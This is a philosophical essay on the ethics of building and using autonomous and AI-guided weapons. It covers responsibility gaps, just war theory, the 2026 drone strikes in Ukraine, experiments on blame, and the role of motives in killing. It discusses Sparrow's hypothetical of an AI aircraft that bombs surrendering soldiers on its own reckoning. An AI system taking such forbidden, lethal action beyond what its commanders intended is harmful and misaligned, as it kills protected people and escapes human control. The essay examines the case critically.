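# Is it wrong to build intelligent machines that can be made to kill?

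## What is being asked about machines built to kill

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the United States Department of Defense adopted nearly that wording in 2012, and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch generally use something similar. Some old weapons arguably fit this definition. More than two dozen militaries have close-in guns that protect ships and bases from missiles. Normally an operator picks out the incoming threats, but if too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires until someone overrides it. Weapons built around learning machines are newer. A learning machine is a system whose behaviour comes largely from training or experience rather than from rules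 that somebody wrote.

People who say it is wrong to build intelligent machines that can be made to kill may mean any of four things: that building the machine is wrong, that using it is wrong, that its makers wrong the machine itself, or that its designers have an obligation because of how it tends to behave. A designer here is any person, team or company that builds, trains or specifies the machine.

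An invented case shows that these questions can have different answers. A team trains a gun to shoot down missiles aimed at a harbour town, and the gun saves the town. It is hard to see a wrong so far. Years later another commander turns the same gun on passenger jets. That use is murder, but it does not make the original building wrong. If the training recordings contained almost no airliners, so that the gun tends to fire at anything large that descends quickly, the designers bear some blame even if no airliner ever comes within range. If, much less plausibly, the gun's controller also feels dread whenever the alarm sounds, defending the town may still be right, but what was done to the controller needs its own justification. Conversely, a government that built the gun in breach of a promise to its neighbours was wrong to build it, but may still be right to fire it once a missile is in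 the air.

The gun's readiness to fire at large descending objects is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Designers of learning machines give them dispositions that nobody chose. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020), a philosopher's survey of the field, attributes this to training, which extracts patterns from data without the programmer really knowing which patterns the system relies on. In Iraq, for example, some American units used a planning tool to pick safe routes for convoys. Convoys had stopped using one of the most dangerous roads, so the tool received no new reports of attacks there and eventually rated the road among the safer ones. It recommended the road, and soldiers died in an attack there. Pfaff (2020), who teaches ethics and strategy at the US Army War College, uses this case in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive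 Technologies* to ask when an operator can reasonably trust such a system. The case also raises a question about the designers, since no one involved had wanted a tool that recommended dangerous roads.

### Who can do wrong, and who can suffer it

A being has moral status if others can wrong the being itself, and not only its owner. A being is a morally responsible agent if others can fairly praise or blame it for what it does. People can easily confuse the two because ordinary adults have moral status and are also morally responsible agents.

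An infant has moral status but no responsibility. Anyone who harms an infant wrongs it, but an infant who kills someone by pulling the trigger of a pistol left in its cot has done nothing blameworthy. A dog is in much the same position. Someone who beats a guard dog wrongs the dog as well as its owner, but if the dog mauls a visitor, people blame the handler who trained it to attack. An adult soldier has both moral status and responsibility. Others can wrong him, for example by sending him to die for nothing, and can blame him for shooting a prisoner.

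Müller divides the ethics of AI into questions about systems as objects, which people make and use, and questions about systems as subjects, where the ethics is for the systems themselves. For weapons, the second group needs to be divided again, because a machine might have duties without being owed anything, or the reverse. To explain what having duties would require, Pfaff borrows a test from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, which says that a moral agent must be able to detect that it may cause harm or neglect a duty, and regulate its behaviour accordingly. He adds the philosopher John Haugeland's requirement that the agent must care about any of this. A machine could conceivably meet the first requirement but not the second.

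The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) holds that no machine is yet a moral agent and that armies today have only tools that operators use. Even if that is right about responsibility, it doesn't settle whether machines have moral status, since infants and dogs have moral status without being moral agents.

The case of child soldiers shows why the difference matters for war. According to Pfaff, Hin-Yan Liu argues that anyone who recruits a child soldier commits two wrongs. The recruiter victimises the child, and also puts someone on the battlefield who cannot be held responsible for their actions. Liu thinks using autonomous weapons repeats the second wrong, and that states should ban them for that reason. It leads to a responsibility gap, where a machine does wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The first wrong applies to autonomous weapons only if they have moral status, and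 a lawyer could accept Liu's whole case against them without believing that they do.

### Why soldiers may kill at all

*Jus in bello* is the set of moral and legal rules on how a war may be fought, whichever side is in the right. Arguments about machines mostly concern two of these rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* lists a third duty alongside them, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

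Distinction and proportionality require different abilities. A weapon that recognises a type of object may do part of distinction quite well but be unable to judge proportionality. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a missile that loiters until it detects a certain kind of radar. It identifies the radar correctly whether the radar stands on a military base or on top of a school and, as Horowitz points out, will destroy it in either case.

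Both rules assume that killing enemy soldiers is sometimes allowed, which is strange, since most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. The traditional justification, which Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), is that soldiers lose their immunity from attack because they threaten others. This applies to soldiers on both sides, until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), rejects this equal treatment of the two sides. He thinks a person becomes liable to defensive killing by being responsible for an unjust threat, so soldiers who fight for a just cause by just means keep their immunity. Most accounts still permit killing some soldiers, and they base that permission on threat or responsibility for threat rather than on guilt or punishment.

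An autonomous weapon is like a soldier in that it poses a threat, so the enemy may destroy it. But on the traditional view soldiers endanger one another, whereas a machine, if it has no moral status, endangers people without having a life to lose. It is unclear whether this difference weakens the permission to kill. An artillery crew far behind the front also kills people who cannot shoot back at it, and few people think the law should forbid artillery for that reason.

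### Weapons, and models that can become weapons

"Can be made to kill" covers two kinds of machine. The first is built only as a weapon, such as an image classifier trained to find armoured vehicles and wired to a warhead. The second is a general-purpose model that its designers trained for writing, programming or analysing images, but that someone else could use to kill. That person may only need to get access to the model and give it instructions, or may need to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves.

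Weapons are hard to separate from general tools because the two can share technology. *Warfare* notes that a self-driving car and a weapon that finds its own targets rely on very similar computer vision, though the training data may differ, so companies that improve consumer products also advance military technology. It would be odd to conclude that everyone who improves a camera's object recognition is building a weapon. But Müller is right that technologies make some uses easier and therefore more frequent, and this applies to general tools too. He therefore asks for responsible design as well as responsible use. A weapon's designer intends it to be able to kill, while the designer of a general model may only foresee that somebody will try to make it kill. What the designer of a general model owes depends on how likely that is and how much he could do to prevent it.

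The question is no longer hypothetical. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI laboratories to allow their models to be used for all lawful purposes.

### What fielded weapons do without a human decision

Horowitz wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons did not generally exist, but the war in Ukraine has made that out of date. Both armies now routinely use "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator finds and designates a target and software keeps the drone locked on to it for the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. In the ministry's tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres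 away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A person still chooses the target, so these drones fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

Some weapons already appear to choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and a New York Times investigation concluded that no human had picked its final target. Operators had sent it towards a petrol station, and as it approached, software trained to recognise certain objects selected what to hit, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence: the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. They also carried a small Nvidia computer whose unencrypted contents included terrain images and code. Experts said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained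 to attack.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* notes that Nvidia confirmed the modules in the reporters' photographs were its Jetson Orin computers, so the hardware is not in much doubt. The account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officers, specialists and forensic investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Outlook India found no public Russian confirmation, and Meduza observes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The reconstruction seems likely to be right, but it is not certain.

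The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. They died because it crashed, which can also happen to a drone with a pilot. People chose the petrol station as the target, and whether it was a lawful one is a question about their decision. They left software to select which object at the station to hit, and when. That meets the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. But it is far less than handing over the whole search for targets.

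Claims that the July strike was a "first" need the same care. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her claim is limited to documented civilian deaths, Russian drones and fully autonomous targeting. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, described three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and used software to coordinate when to strike. The account doesn't make clear how much else the software controlled.

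Militaries are under pressure to make weapons more autonomous because enemies can jam the control links that remotely operated weapons depend on. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will push humans out of targeting completely.

### From objections to use to objections to building

Some objections to autonomous weapons are objections in principle, which would stand even if the machine worked perfectly. One example is that no machine should ever kill a person, however accurate it is. Other objections are contingent. They rest on present faults or likely effects, such as a machine's inability to tell a fighter from a civilian, and could lapse if those changed. Pfaff similarly distinguishes the question of whether these weapons are evil in themselves from the hazards that come with them, such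 as a lower threshold for going to war or too much trust in the machine.

The arguments in favour divide in the same way, though their defenders mention this less often. Horowitz sets out the best-known one, that human soldiers kill unnecessarily out of rage, revenge and fatigue, and that machines free of these might kill fewer civilians. This could turn out to be a very strong reason, but it is contingent, because it no longer holds if the machines make enough mistakes of their own.

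Even if nobody may ever use an autonomous weapon against human beings, it does not follow that nobody may build one. Defence is the clearest counterexample. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. A team that wants to know whether the sheeting works has good reason to build a similar drone and fly it, unarmed, at an empty tank. The law on chemical weapons makes a similar exception. It bans their development and use but lets states keep small quantities of toxic agents for research into protection. Dual use is another counterexample, since much of what goes into the weapon also has innocent uses. Nvidia, for example, says that the Jetson is a consumer product for students, developers and startups, and is not designed for the military.

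Deterrence is a harder case, because a state might build the weapon hoping that it will keep the peace and that no one will ever switch it on. Philosophers argued about nuclear deterrence for decades, because a credible threat seems to require a real intention to carry it out, and it is doubtful that one may intend what one may not do. Human forces leave some room for bluff, since the officer with the key can refuse to turn it, but a machine set to retaliate automatically leaves none once it is activated. Its designers have had to build in a disposition to retaliate that everyone hopes it will never act on.

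Getting from "it is wrong to use" to "it is wrong to build" requires a further premise. It could be that the designer builds the machine so that someone will use it wrongly, and so takes part in the wrong. Or it could be that building the machine makes wrongful use, by the builder or by anyone who buys, copies or steals the design, so likely that the good it might do cannot outweigh the risk. This second premise has become easier to defend. A Ukrainian firm sells a target-lock module from $150, and Hindustan Times finds that neither of the two main export-control arrangements covers autonomy software for small drones. Some builders also cannot claim that use is remote. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 order to prepare a whole military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, with an acquisition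 process that stresses rapid testing and fielding.

Pfaff makes the main argument on the other side. He wrote in 2020 that rivals of the United States are developing these systems without such scruples, so the Pentagon has little choice but to keep up. This is a serious reason if the weapons have some permissible use, because a state that cannot defend its people fails them. It does not justify developing a weapon that is wrong in every use, and Pfaff says the only appropriate course in that case would be to work for an international ban instead. His claim about rivals also needs rechecking over time. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons with military AI must remain under human control. That statement may or may not be sincere, but any rival can cite American programmes just as Pfaff cites Chinese ones.

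Governments have not settled whether rules should cover the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use. The Red Cross wants states to restrict both. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the November 2026 conference in Geneva agreed on two years of work towards an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

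## The robot that bombs surrendering soldiers, and who answers for it

The most discussed argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap comes from *Killer Robots* by Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University. He imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. In his example, the targeting worked, nobody gave a confusing order, and the machine knew the situation and the likely result. It also had reasons of a sort. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, or it may have been avenging other robots. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the pilot is a machine.

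Sparrow explains in a note that the machine need not think of these reasons in words. Its programmers may have told it to preserve their own side's forces, damage enemy morale and collect data on new bombs. A calculation that weighs those objectives could favour the bombing, and an observer would then describe the result as a motive.

His argument concerns machines that form and revise something like beliefs and goals from experience, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. It doesn't cover the weapons that armies had in 2007, which he thought raised no new ethical question. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia probably belongs with those weapons, since all it seems to have done on its own was match objects to categories from its training. To "answer for" an act here means to bear moral responsibility for it, so as to deserve blame or punishment if it was wrong. The argument runs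 roughly as follows.

1. An army may fight with a type of weapon only if, as a rule, someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon chooses to kill, its programmers cannot fairly answer for the death.
3. The officer who sent it cannot fairly answer for the death either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So armies may not fight with highly autonomous weapons.

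Sparrow supports the first premise in two ways. First, he argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that it owes their relatives an account of who killed them and why. He later built a separate argument on respect. Second, he argues that courts cannot try war crimes without defendants, and that armies that fear no trials will probably fight worse wars. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically do so. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

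The premise covers lawful deaths as well as unlawful ones, so the argument rules out even a machine that never broke the laws of war. It is almost an objection in principle, because it would stop applying only if machines could one day be held responsible for what they do.

### Programmer, commander, machine

A careless programmer can be at fault, but Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing a careful one. First, the programmer may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, so whoever uses it anyway has accepted the risk. Second, if the machine learns from experience, its choices may depend as much on that experience as on his code. Blaming him would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

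The comparison with parents is less helpful than it first seems. The parents of a thirty-year-old burglar escape blame partly because they no longer control him, but also because he can be blamed himself. According to the fourth premise, the machine cannot be blamed. The cases would match only if the child left home without ever becoming responsible for his actions.

Sparrow could reply that the parents are excused because they lack control, whether or not anyone else can be blamed. The case of James Bulger, a toddler abducted and killed by two ten-year-old boys in Britain in 1993, gives him some support. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject most of what Sparrow says about weapons, but they agree that if the boys' parents could not have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. But a weapons designer, unlike those parents, has trained the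 killer to kill and given it a weapon.

Sparrow thinks we can blame the officer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes in the way we blame him for stray artillery shells only if the weapon is merely imprecise. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target, and people hold him responsible when they do. Armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. But they want intelligent weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more often than artillery does, so autonomy can't just mean a wider scatter of shells. It has to mean that the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it. Punishing him for the bombing would then be punishing him for a decision he neither made nor controlled. Sparrow leaves open what exactly it means that the machine "could" have done otherwise, as part of the old puzzle about free will.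 That is a real weakness, because a learning machine may be unpredictable for much more ordinary reasons than free will.

Sparrow accepts that making a person approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while, but he did not expect this to last, because battles are becoming too fast for human decisions and enemies can attack the radio link. The war in Ukraine has proved him right about jamming, at least. He also points out that a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile is relying on the computer's judgement anyway.

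That leaves the machine, which Sparrow argues could deserve blame only if it could be punished, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity, and unless we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard, and adds that a machine that did would be a moral person, whose death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's.

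### What the child soldiers prove

Sparrow then has to explain how a machine can be independent enough to relieve its commander of blame, yet not be to blame itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers. Child soldiers make plans and decisions, so the adults who send them do not fully control them, but they don't understand what they do well enough to deserve punishment. This lack of control has little to do with reliability. Sending a child assassin may be a surer way to kill one particular person than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child could still turn and shoot somebody else. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons, like child soldiers, to fall somewhere between tools and responsible adults, and to stay there for the foreseeable future.

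Sparrow remarks in a note that the lack of responsibility is far from the only, or even the main, thing wrong with using children in war. The main wrong is presumably the other one Liu identified, the harm to the children themselves, which has no counterpart in a machine without moral status. Sparrow is right that a machine, like a child soldier, can act on its own without being responsible for what it does. But he still has to show that nobody else is responsible either, and the example of child soldiers counts against that claim.

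Simpson and Müller make the objection using the example of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and forced them to fight. They argue that Joseph Kony, who led the army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Because Kony wanted massacres, this case may be too easy, so they add one in which nobody intends harm. Learning to drive is acceptable, but someone who gives a learner the keys and leaves him alone on the road is negligent and responsible if he crashes, even if the learner can almost drive.

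This objection attacks the third premise, which excuses the commander. I think it succeeds against most commanders, but it is weaker against a careful one whose machine has passed every reasonable test. That officer is more like a driving examiner than a negligent instructor. If a newly licensed driver deliberately runs someone over, we blame the driver rather than the examiner, but in Sparrow's case no person fills the driver's role.

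### How much can a commander take on?

Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* attacks the same premise differently, starting from how armies already divide blame. The title refers to the narrow responsibility of whoever does the killing, as opposed to those who started the war. Schieman argues that soldiers have never carried this responsibility alone. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to enlist him, and before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was guilty, but so were his superiors, because they left a rifle in the hands of a man who could not or would not tell civilians from fighters. Schieman thinks an officer who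 deploys a capable but morally blind machine is in the same position.

The law supports Schieman up to a point. After the Second World War the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, and the Yamashita standard covers what a commander should have known as well as what he knew. Schieman applies this to the American Captor mine, a 1970s weapon that lay on the seabed and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine could not tell whether there was a war on, so naval officers had to know that and choose where and when to use it accordingly. He recommends treating cleverer machines as cautiously as the law treats teenagers, who get less freedom than they seem able to handle. He answers the complaint that this is unfair to commanders by saying, more or less, that command has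 never been fair.

The Green case gives Sparrow a good answer. Schieman himself says the officers' blame is more or less independent of Green's. They would have been negligent even if Green had never killed anyone. So if a machine had committed the murders, the officers would still answer for their negligence, but nobody would answer for the murders as Green did. If the officers had not been negligent, nobody would be to blame at all.

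Legal doctrine has the same difficulty. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, reviews the options using the legal scholar Neha Jain's work. If a woman gives her ten-year-old son poison, tells him it is sugar and asks him to put it in his father's tea, the law treats her as the killer. But she must have known or intended what would happen, and the officer in Sparrow's case did neither. Command responsibility has a lower threshold, since a military commander may be liable for what he negligently failed to know. A court must still decide what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, which is hard to say when the machine's behaviour has no precedent.

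Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, try to avoid the question of fault. They accept that neither the programmer nor the machine can answer for the bombing, and that it would be unfair simply to blame an officer afterwards. But they dispute the fifth premise, that nobody else could be responsible. They argue that a president or general could agree in advance, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". A ship's captain already does something similar when he accepts blame for his officers' conduct, including conduct he did nothing to cause. If nobody will agree to this, the machines should not be deployed. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse the weapons, and they suspect that asking real commanders to make this commitment might be enough to keep the weapons from being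 used.

This is an attractive way to make leaders careful, but it is less clear that it closes the gap, because agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother may sincerely offer to serve her son's prison sentence, but no court would think justice had been done if she did. Champagne and Tonkens would say that the general, unlike the mother, also chose to send the machine. That is true, but if the choice was reckless, she is to blame for making it, and her signature adds little. The signature may also fall short of what Sparrow thinks armies owe the relatives. They would know who will take the punishment, but the general couldn't tell them why the machine killed these men.

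### Must someone be to blame for every death?

Simpson and Müller's second argument is against the first premise. If a bridge marked for five tonnes falls under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it falls in a flood that engineers expect once in three hundred years, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, since the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. Someone may owe compensation for a failure beyond that level even though nobody is to blame. A drug company that sells a useful malaria pill, knowing that one patient in a thousand will hallucinate, is in this position.

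An army might claim the same for a robot that kills, for example, one civilian for every hundred enemy fighters. The obvious objection is that the civilians never agreed to this and others benefit. To address it, Simpson and Müller compare four policies for a population of 20 million people, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
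|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were, and those people can reasonably object. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but it isn't possible in war, because robots remove all the risk from one side's soldiers and only some of it from the other side's civilians. So Simpson and Müller think using robots is acceptable if it resembles G. They require that civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human army, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows.

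In an invented district of 100,000 civilians, a human army would wrongly kill 50, a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each person. Robots would wrongly kill 30, so they pass the first condition. But if a better sensor that is already available would reduce the number to 20, they fail the second, and whoever skipped the sensor is to blame. With the sensor fitted, the robots would still wrongly kill 20 people, and on this view perhaps nobody is to blame for any of those deaths.

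But the average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. One robot that Simpson and Müller consider workable would attack pickup trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. Suppose that, before the better sensor, 20 of the 30 deaths fall on the 5,000 people in the district who drive ordinary pickups. Their risk is then 1 in 250, eight times what the human army would have imposed, even though total deaths have dropped from 50 to 30. This is policy F again, and by Simpson and Müller's own reasoning the drivers can refuse it. Since learning machines tend to repeat the same mistake, a regulator would need to look at who dies as well as how many.

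Sparrow can also reply that the bombing was not a malfunction. Simpson and Müller more or less concede this, because they apply tolerance levels only to machines whose goals the programmers have fixed, and rely on the argument about Kony for anything more independent. The philosopher Zac Cogley develops the point in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* with the example of a battalion whose improved training makes it safer for civilians than any before it. If one of its soldiers murdered a prisoner, nobody would drop the charge because the battalion's overall rate was within tolerance. So the first premise is too strong for ordinary machinery, where some deaths are nobody's fault, but it remains plausible for deliberate killing. The dispute is over whether a learning machine's killings are more like machine accidents or deliberate killings.

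### Punishing the machine

Cogley himself rejects the fourth premise and blames the robot. He argues that a robot able to operate among people would have to learn from their criticism, much as people do, and would therefore need what he calls machine guilt. This is an internal state, not necessarily a feeling, that records that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and changes how it judges similar actions later. Disabling such a robot in a way that expressed condemnation could teach it, deter others and restore trust, which are among the usual reasons for punishing people. Cogley grants that this may not be punishment in the strict sense, because it does the robot no harm, so he writes the word with an asterisk. He thinks that complaining that the robot hasn't suffered reflects badly on people's reasons for punishing each other.

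Sparrow would presumably say that this is only repair. The dead soldiers' relatives might well welcome the news that engineers had corrected the aircraft, but that is not what they mean by justice. Cogley's position is also weaker than it looks, since he admits in The Gradient that designers could skip the punishment and just tell the robot that it had done wrong. The problem is worse if a thousand aircraft run the same software, because it is then hard to say which of them should be held guilty.

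How one judges this exchange depends on what one thinks blame is for. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate about machines largely repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially over the role of the reactive attitudes, feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have towards one another. A robot without feelings can be a proper target of blame if blame is mainly a tool for improving behaviour, but this is much less clear if blame is a response to someone's ill will.

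### Whom people actually blame

Many people are willing to blame machines, whether or not machines deserve it. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three experiments based on the plot of a film. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide attack, and then a child enters the blast zone. In the first experiment, 720 people recruited online each read a version in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the strike or cancelled it. They said whether the decision was wrong and rated how much blame the pilot or machine deserved, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who refused to treat the machine as a moral agent, which removed 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. The results for the machines therefore describe only people who accepted a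 machine as a moral agent.

Among them, 26 per cent thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, 20 per cent thought cancelling was wrong and 28 per cent thought launching was wrong. After the researchers adjusted for the overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. The effect was small. A second experiment with 549 people, which compared the pilot only with the AI, found a similar difference of 9.6 points each way.

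Beforehand, between 80 and 83 per cent of participants said the agent should launch the strike, whoever was in charge, so they did not hold machines to a different standard. Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which gave him an excuse for launching and made cancelling worse, while they saw the machine as acting more on its own. The third experiment, with 556 people, fits this explanation. When the story mentioned only once that the drone was "autonomous", the difference between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. When commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though that change narrowly missed significance.

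None of this tested Sparrow's argument directly, because the commanders had approved the strike and participants did not divide the blame between the machine and the people behind it. Kneer and Christen came closer in a later study, *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions* (2024), which put his bombing case to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. They found that people were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it.

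People's willingness to blame a thing doesn't show that it deserves blame. Medieval courts executed pigs for murder, as Cogley mentions in The Gradient. But the second finding should worry anyone who wants commanders and designers to be careful. If calling a weapon autonomous makes the public blame them less, they have a reason to call it autonomous, whatever it can do.

### Designers who cannot predict what they build

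In Sparrow's argument, a designer's responsibility shrinks as the machine becomes harder to predict. This is strange, because designers could then reduce their blame by knowing less about their weapons. Ignorance usually excuses people only if it isn't their fault. A man who releases a tiger in a park is still to blame if it attacks someone, even though he couldn't predict whom it would attack.

Unpredictability is not always a fault. The makers of a strong Go-playing program can't predict its moves, which is why it can beat them, but they know it will never play two stones at once, because the software around it doesn't allow that. Similarly, the designers of a targeting system might have no idea which route it will take to a tank and still have good grounds for thinking it won't attack people who are surrendering. If they can't predict that either, they have a good reason not to arm it,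 and "we could not have known" is a poor excuse if it later bombs prisoners.

Danaher notes that lawyers disagree about whether a reckless person must have recognised the specific harm or only the general kind. For designers, recognising the general kind seems enough. Those in Sparrow's case had told the machine to save its own side's resources and damage enemy morale. Even without foreseeing this particular bombing, they could have seen that killing prisoners serves both aims.

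Testing can only partly rule out such attacks. Suppose a team stages 1,000 surrenders and the machine attacks in none of them. By a standard rule of statistics, this result is still consistent with a true rate of about 3 attacks per 1,000 surrenders. That estimate also assumes that the machine hasn't changed since it was tested. If it keeps learning after delivery, as Sparrow imagines, the tests gradually stop applying to it, and the designers decided to let it keep learning.

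Warning the buyer doesn't always fulfil the manufacturer's duty either. Champagne and Tonkens say that the American military certifies equipment as fit for service, which makes the operator, not the manufacturer, solely responsible for it. This makes sense for a rifle, whose faults an officer can understand. It makes much less sense for a learning machine if the manufacturer can't predict when it will fail. Simpson and Müller would hold engineers to a publicly set tolerance level, and blame the government if it set none. Cogley goes further in The Gradient, and thinks it would be wrong to deploy a machine among civilians if it could not recognise innocence as a reason not to attack, or could not correct itself after a mistake.

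Even after a designer has done all this, the machine may kill prisoners. If it does, he may be no more to blame than an honest drill sergeant whose recruit commits murder despite a clean record. But unlike the recruit, the machine can't stand trial, so the designer has to decide before he builds it how many such killings he is prepared to risk, and be ready to tell the relatives why he thought that number was acceptable.

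## The racist soldier, and whether death by machine wrongs the person killed

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that a killing can break no rule of war and still be objectionable because of the killer's reasons. Their example is a man who hates an ethnic group and would like to murder its members, but is afraid of prison. When a neighbouring country, whose people mostly belong to that group, invades his own, he joins the army and kills a great many of the invaders. He keeps to the laws of war and never shoots a civilian or a prisoner, but he kills each of his targets out of hatred.

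Sparrow imagined a bombing by a robot that was a war crime, and his objection was that nobody could be held responsible for it. The racist soldier commits no crime and can be held responsible for everything he does. If something is still wrong with his killings, the same thing might be wrong with a machine that kills only lawful targets.

The just war tradition gives some support to the idea that his motives matter. Augustine wrote to the Roman general Boniface about the spirit in which a soldier should fight, and Aquinas later quoted him with approval. Most people would also rather send a soldier who isn't racist, if he could do the job equally well. Purves and colleagues think that sending racists to war as a matter of policy would be even worse, because the state would then be endorsing their motives. This is relevant to machines because an army deploys robots on purpose, whereas a few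 racists may enlist without the recruiters noticing.

A machine doesn't hate anyone, so the three philosophers extend the argument by imagining a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by moral reasons. They think armies should regret sending him too, and that a machine is like him. On their view, acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an action. They doubt that a machine has either. It may hold fire when it detects a white flag, but not because the man waving the flag has a claim to be spared.

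They accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if machines killed far fewer civilians. But it is still an objection in principle, because better engineering wouldn't remove it.

### From bad reasons to no reasons

A patient would have little to complain about if she learned that her surgeon operated only for the money, but she would have a serious complaint if she learned that he enjoyed cutting people of her race, even if the operation went perfectly. Having a bad reason is a different fault from lacking a good one, and the example of the racist soldier shows only that the first matters. The example of the sociopath is needed to show that the second matters too, but it is less convincing because much of the unease about sending him to war comes from what he might do when nobody is watching.

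Nathan Wood thinks the same is true of the racist soldier. In *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018), he argues that the example relies on confusing what makes a person good with what makes an act good. He thinks reasons matter in war only because they affect how people behave, and a soldier who hates his enemies is more likely to shoot one who is trying to surrender. We are asked to assume that this soldier never would, but that is hard to keep believing while picturing him.

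Wood concludes that the morality of acts in war ultimately depends only on outcomes, which is hard to accept. Suppose a sniper has two equally lawful and equally useful targets, and shoots one of them because he is black. The outcome is no worse than if the sniper had tossed a coin, but the dead man's family would have a complaint that a coin toss would not have given them. So reasons seem to matter, but this example doesn't help the case against machines much, because a machine without reasons is more like the coin than the sniper. The machine could still show the same racial bias if its training data led it to fire sooner at men of one race. Its designers would then bear some responsibility, whether or not the machine has reasons.
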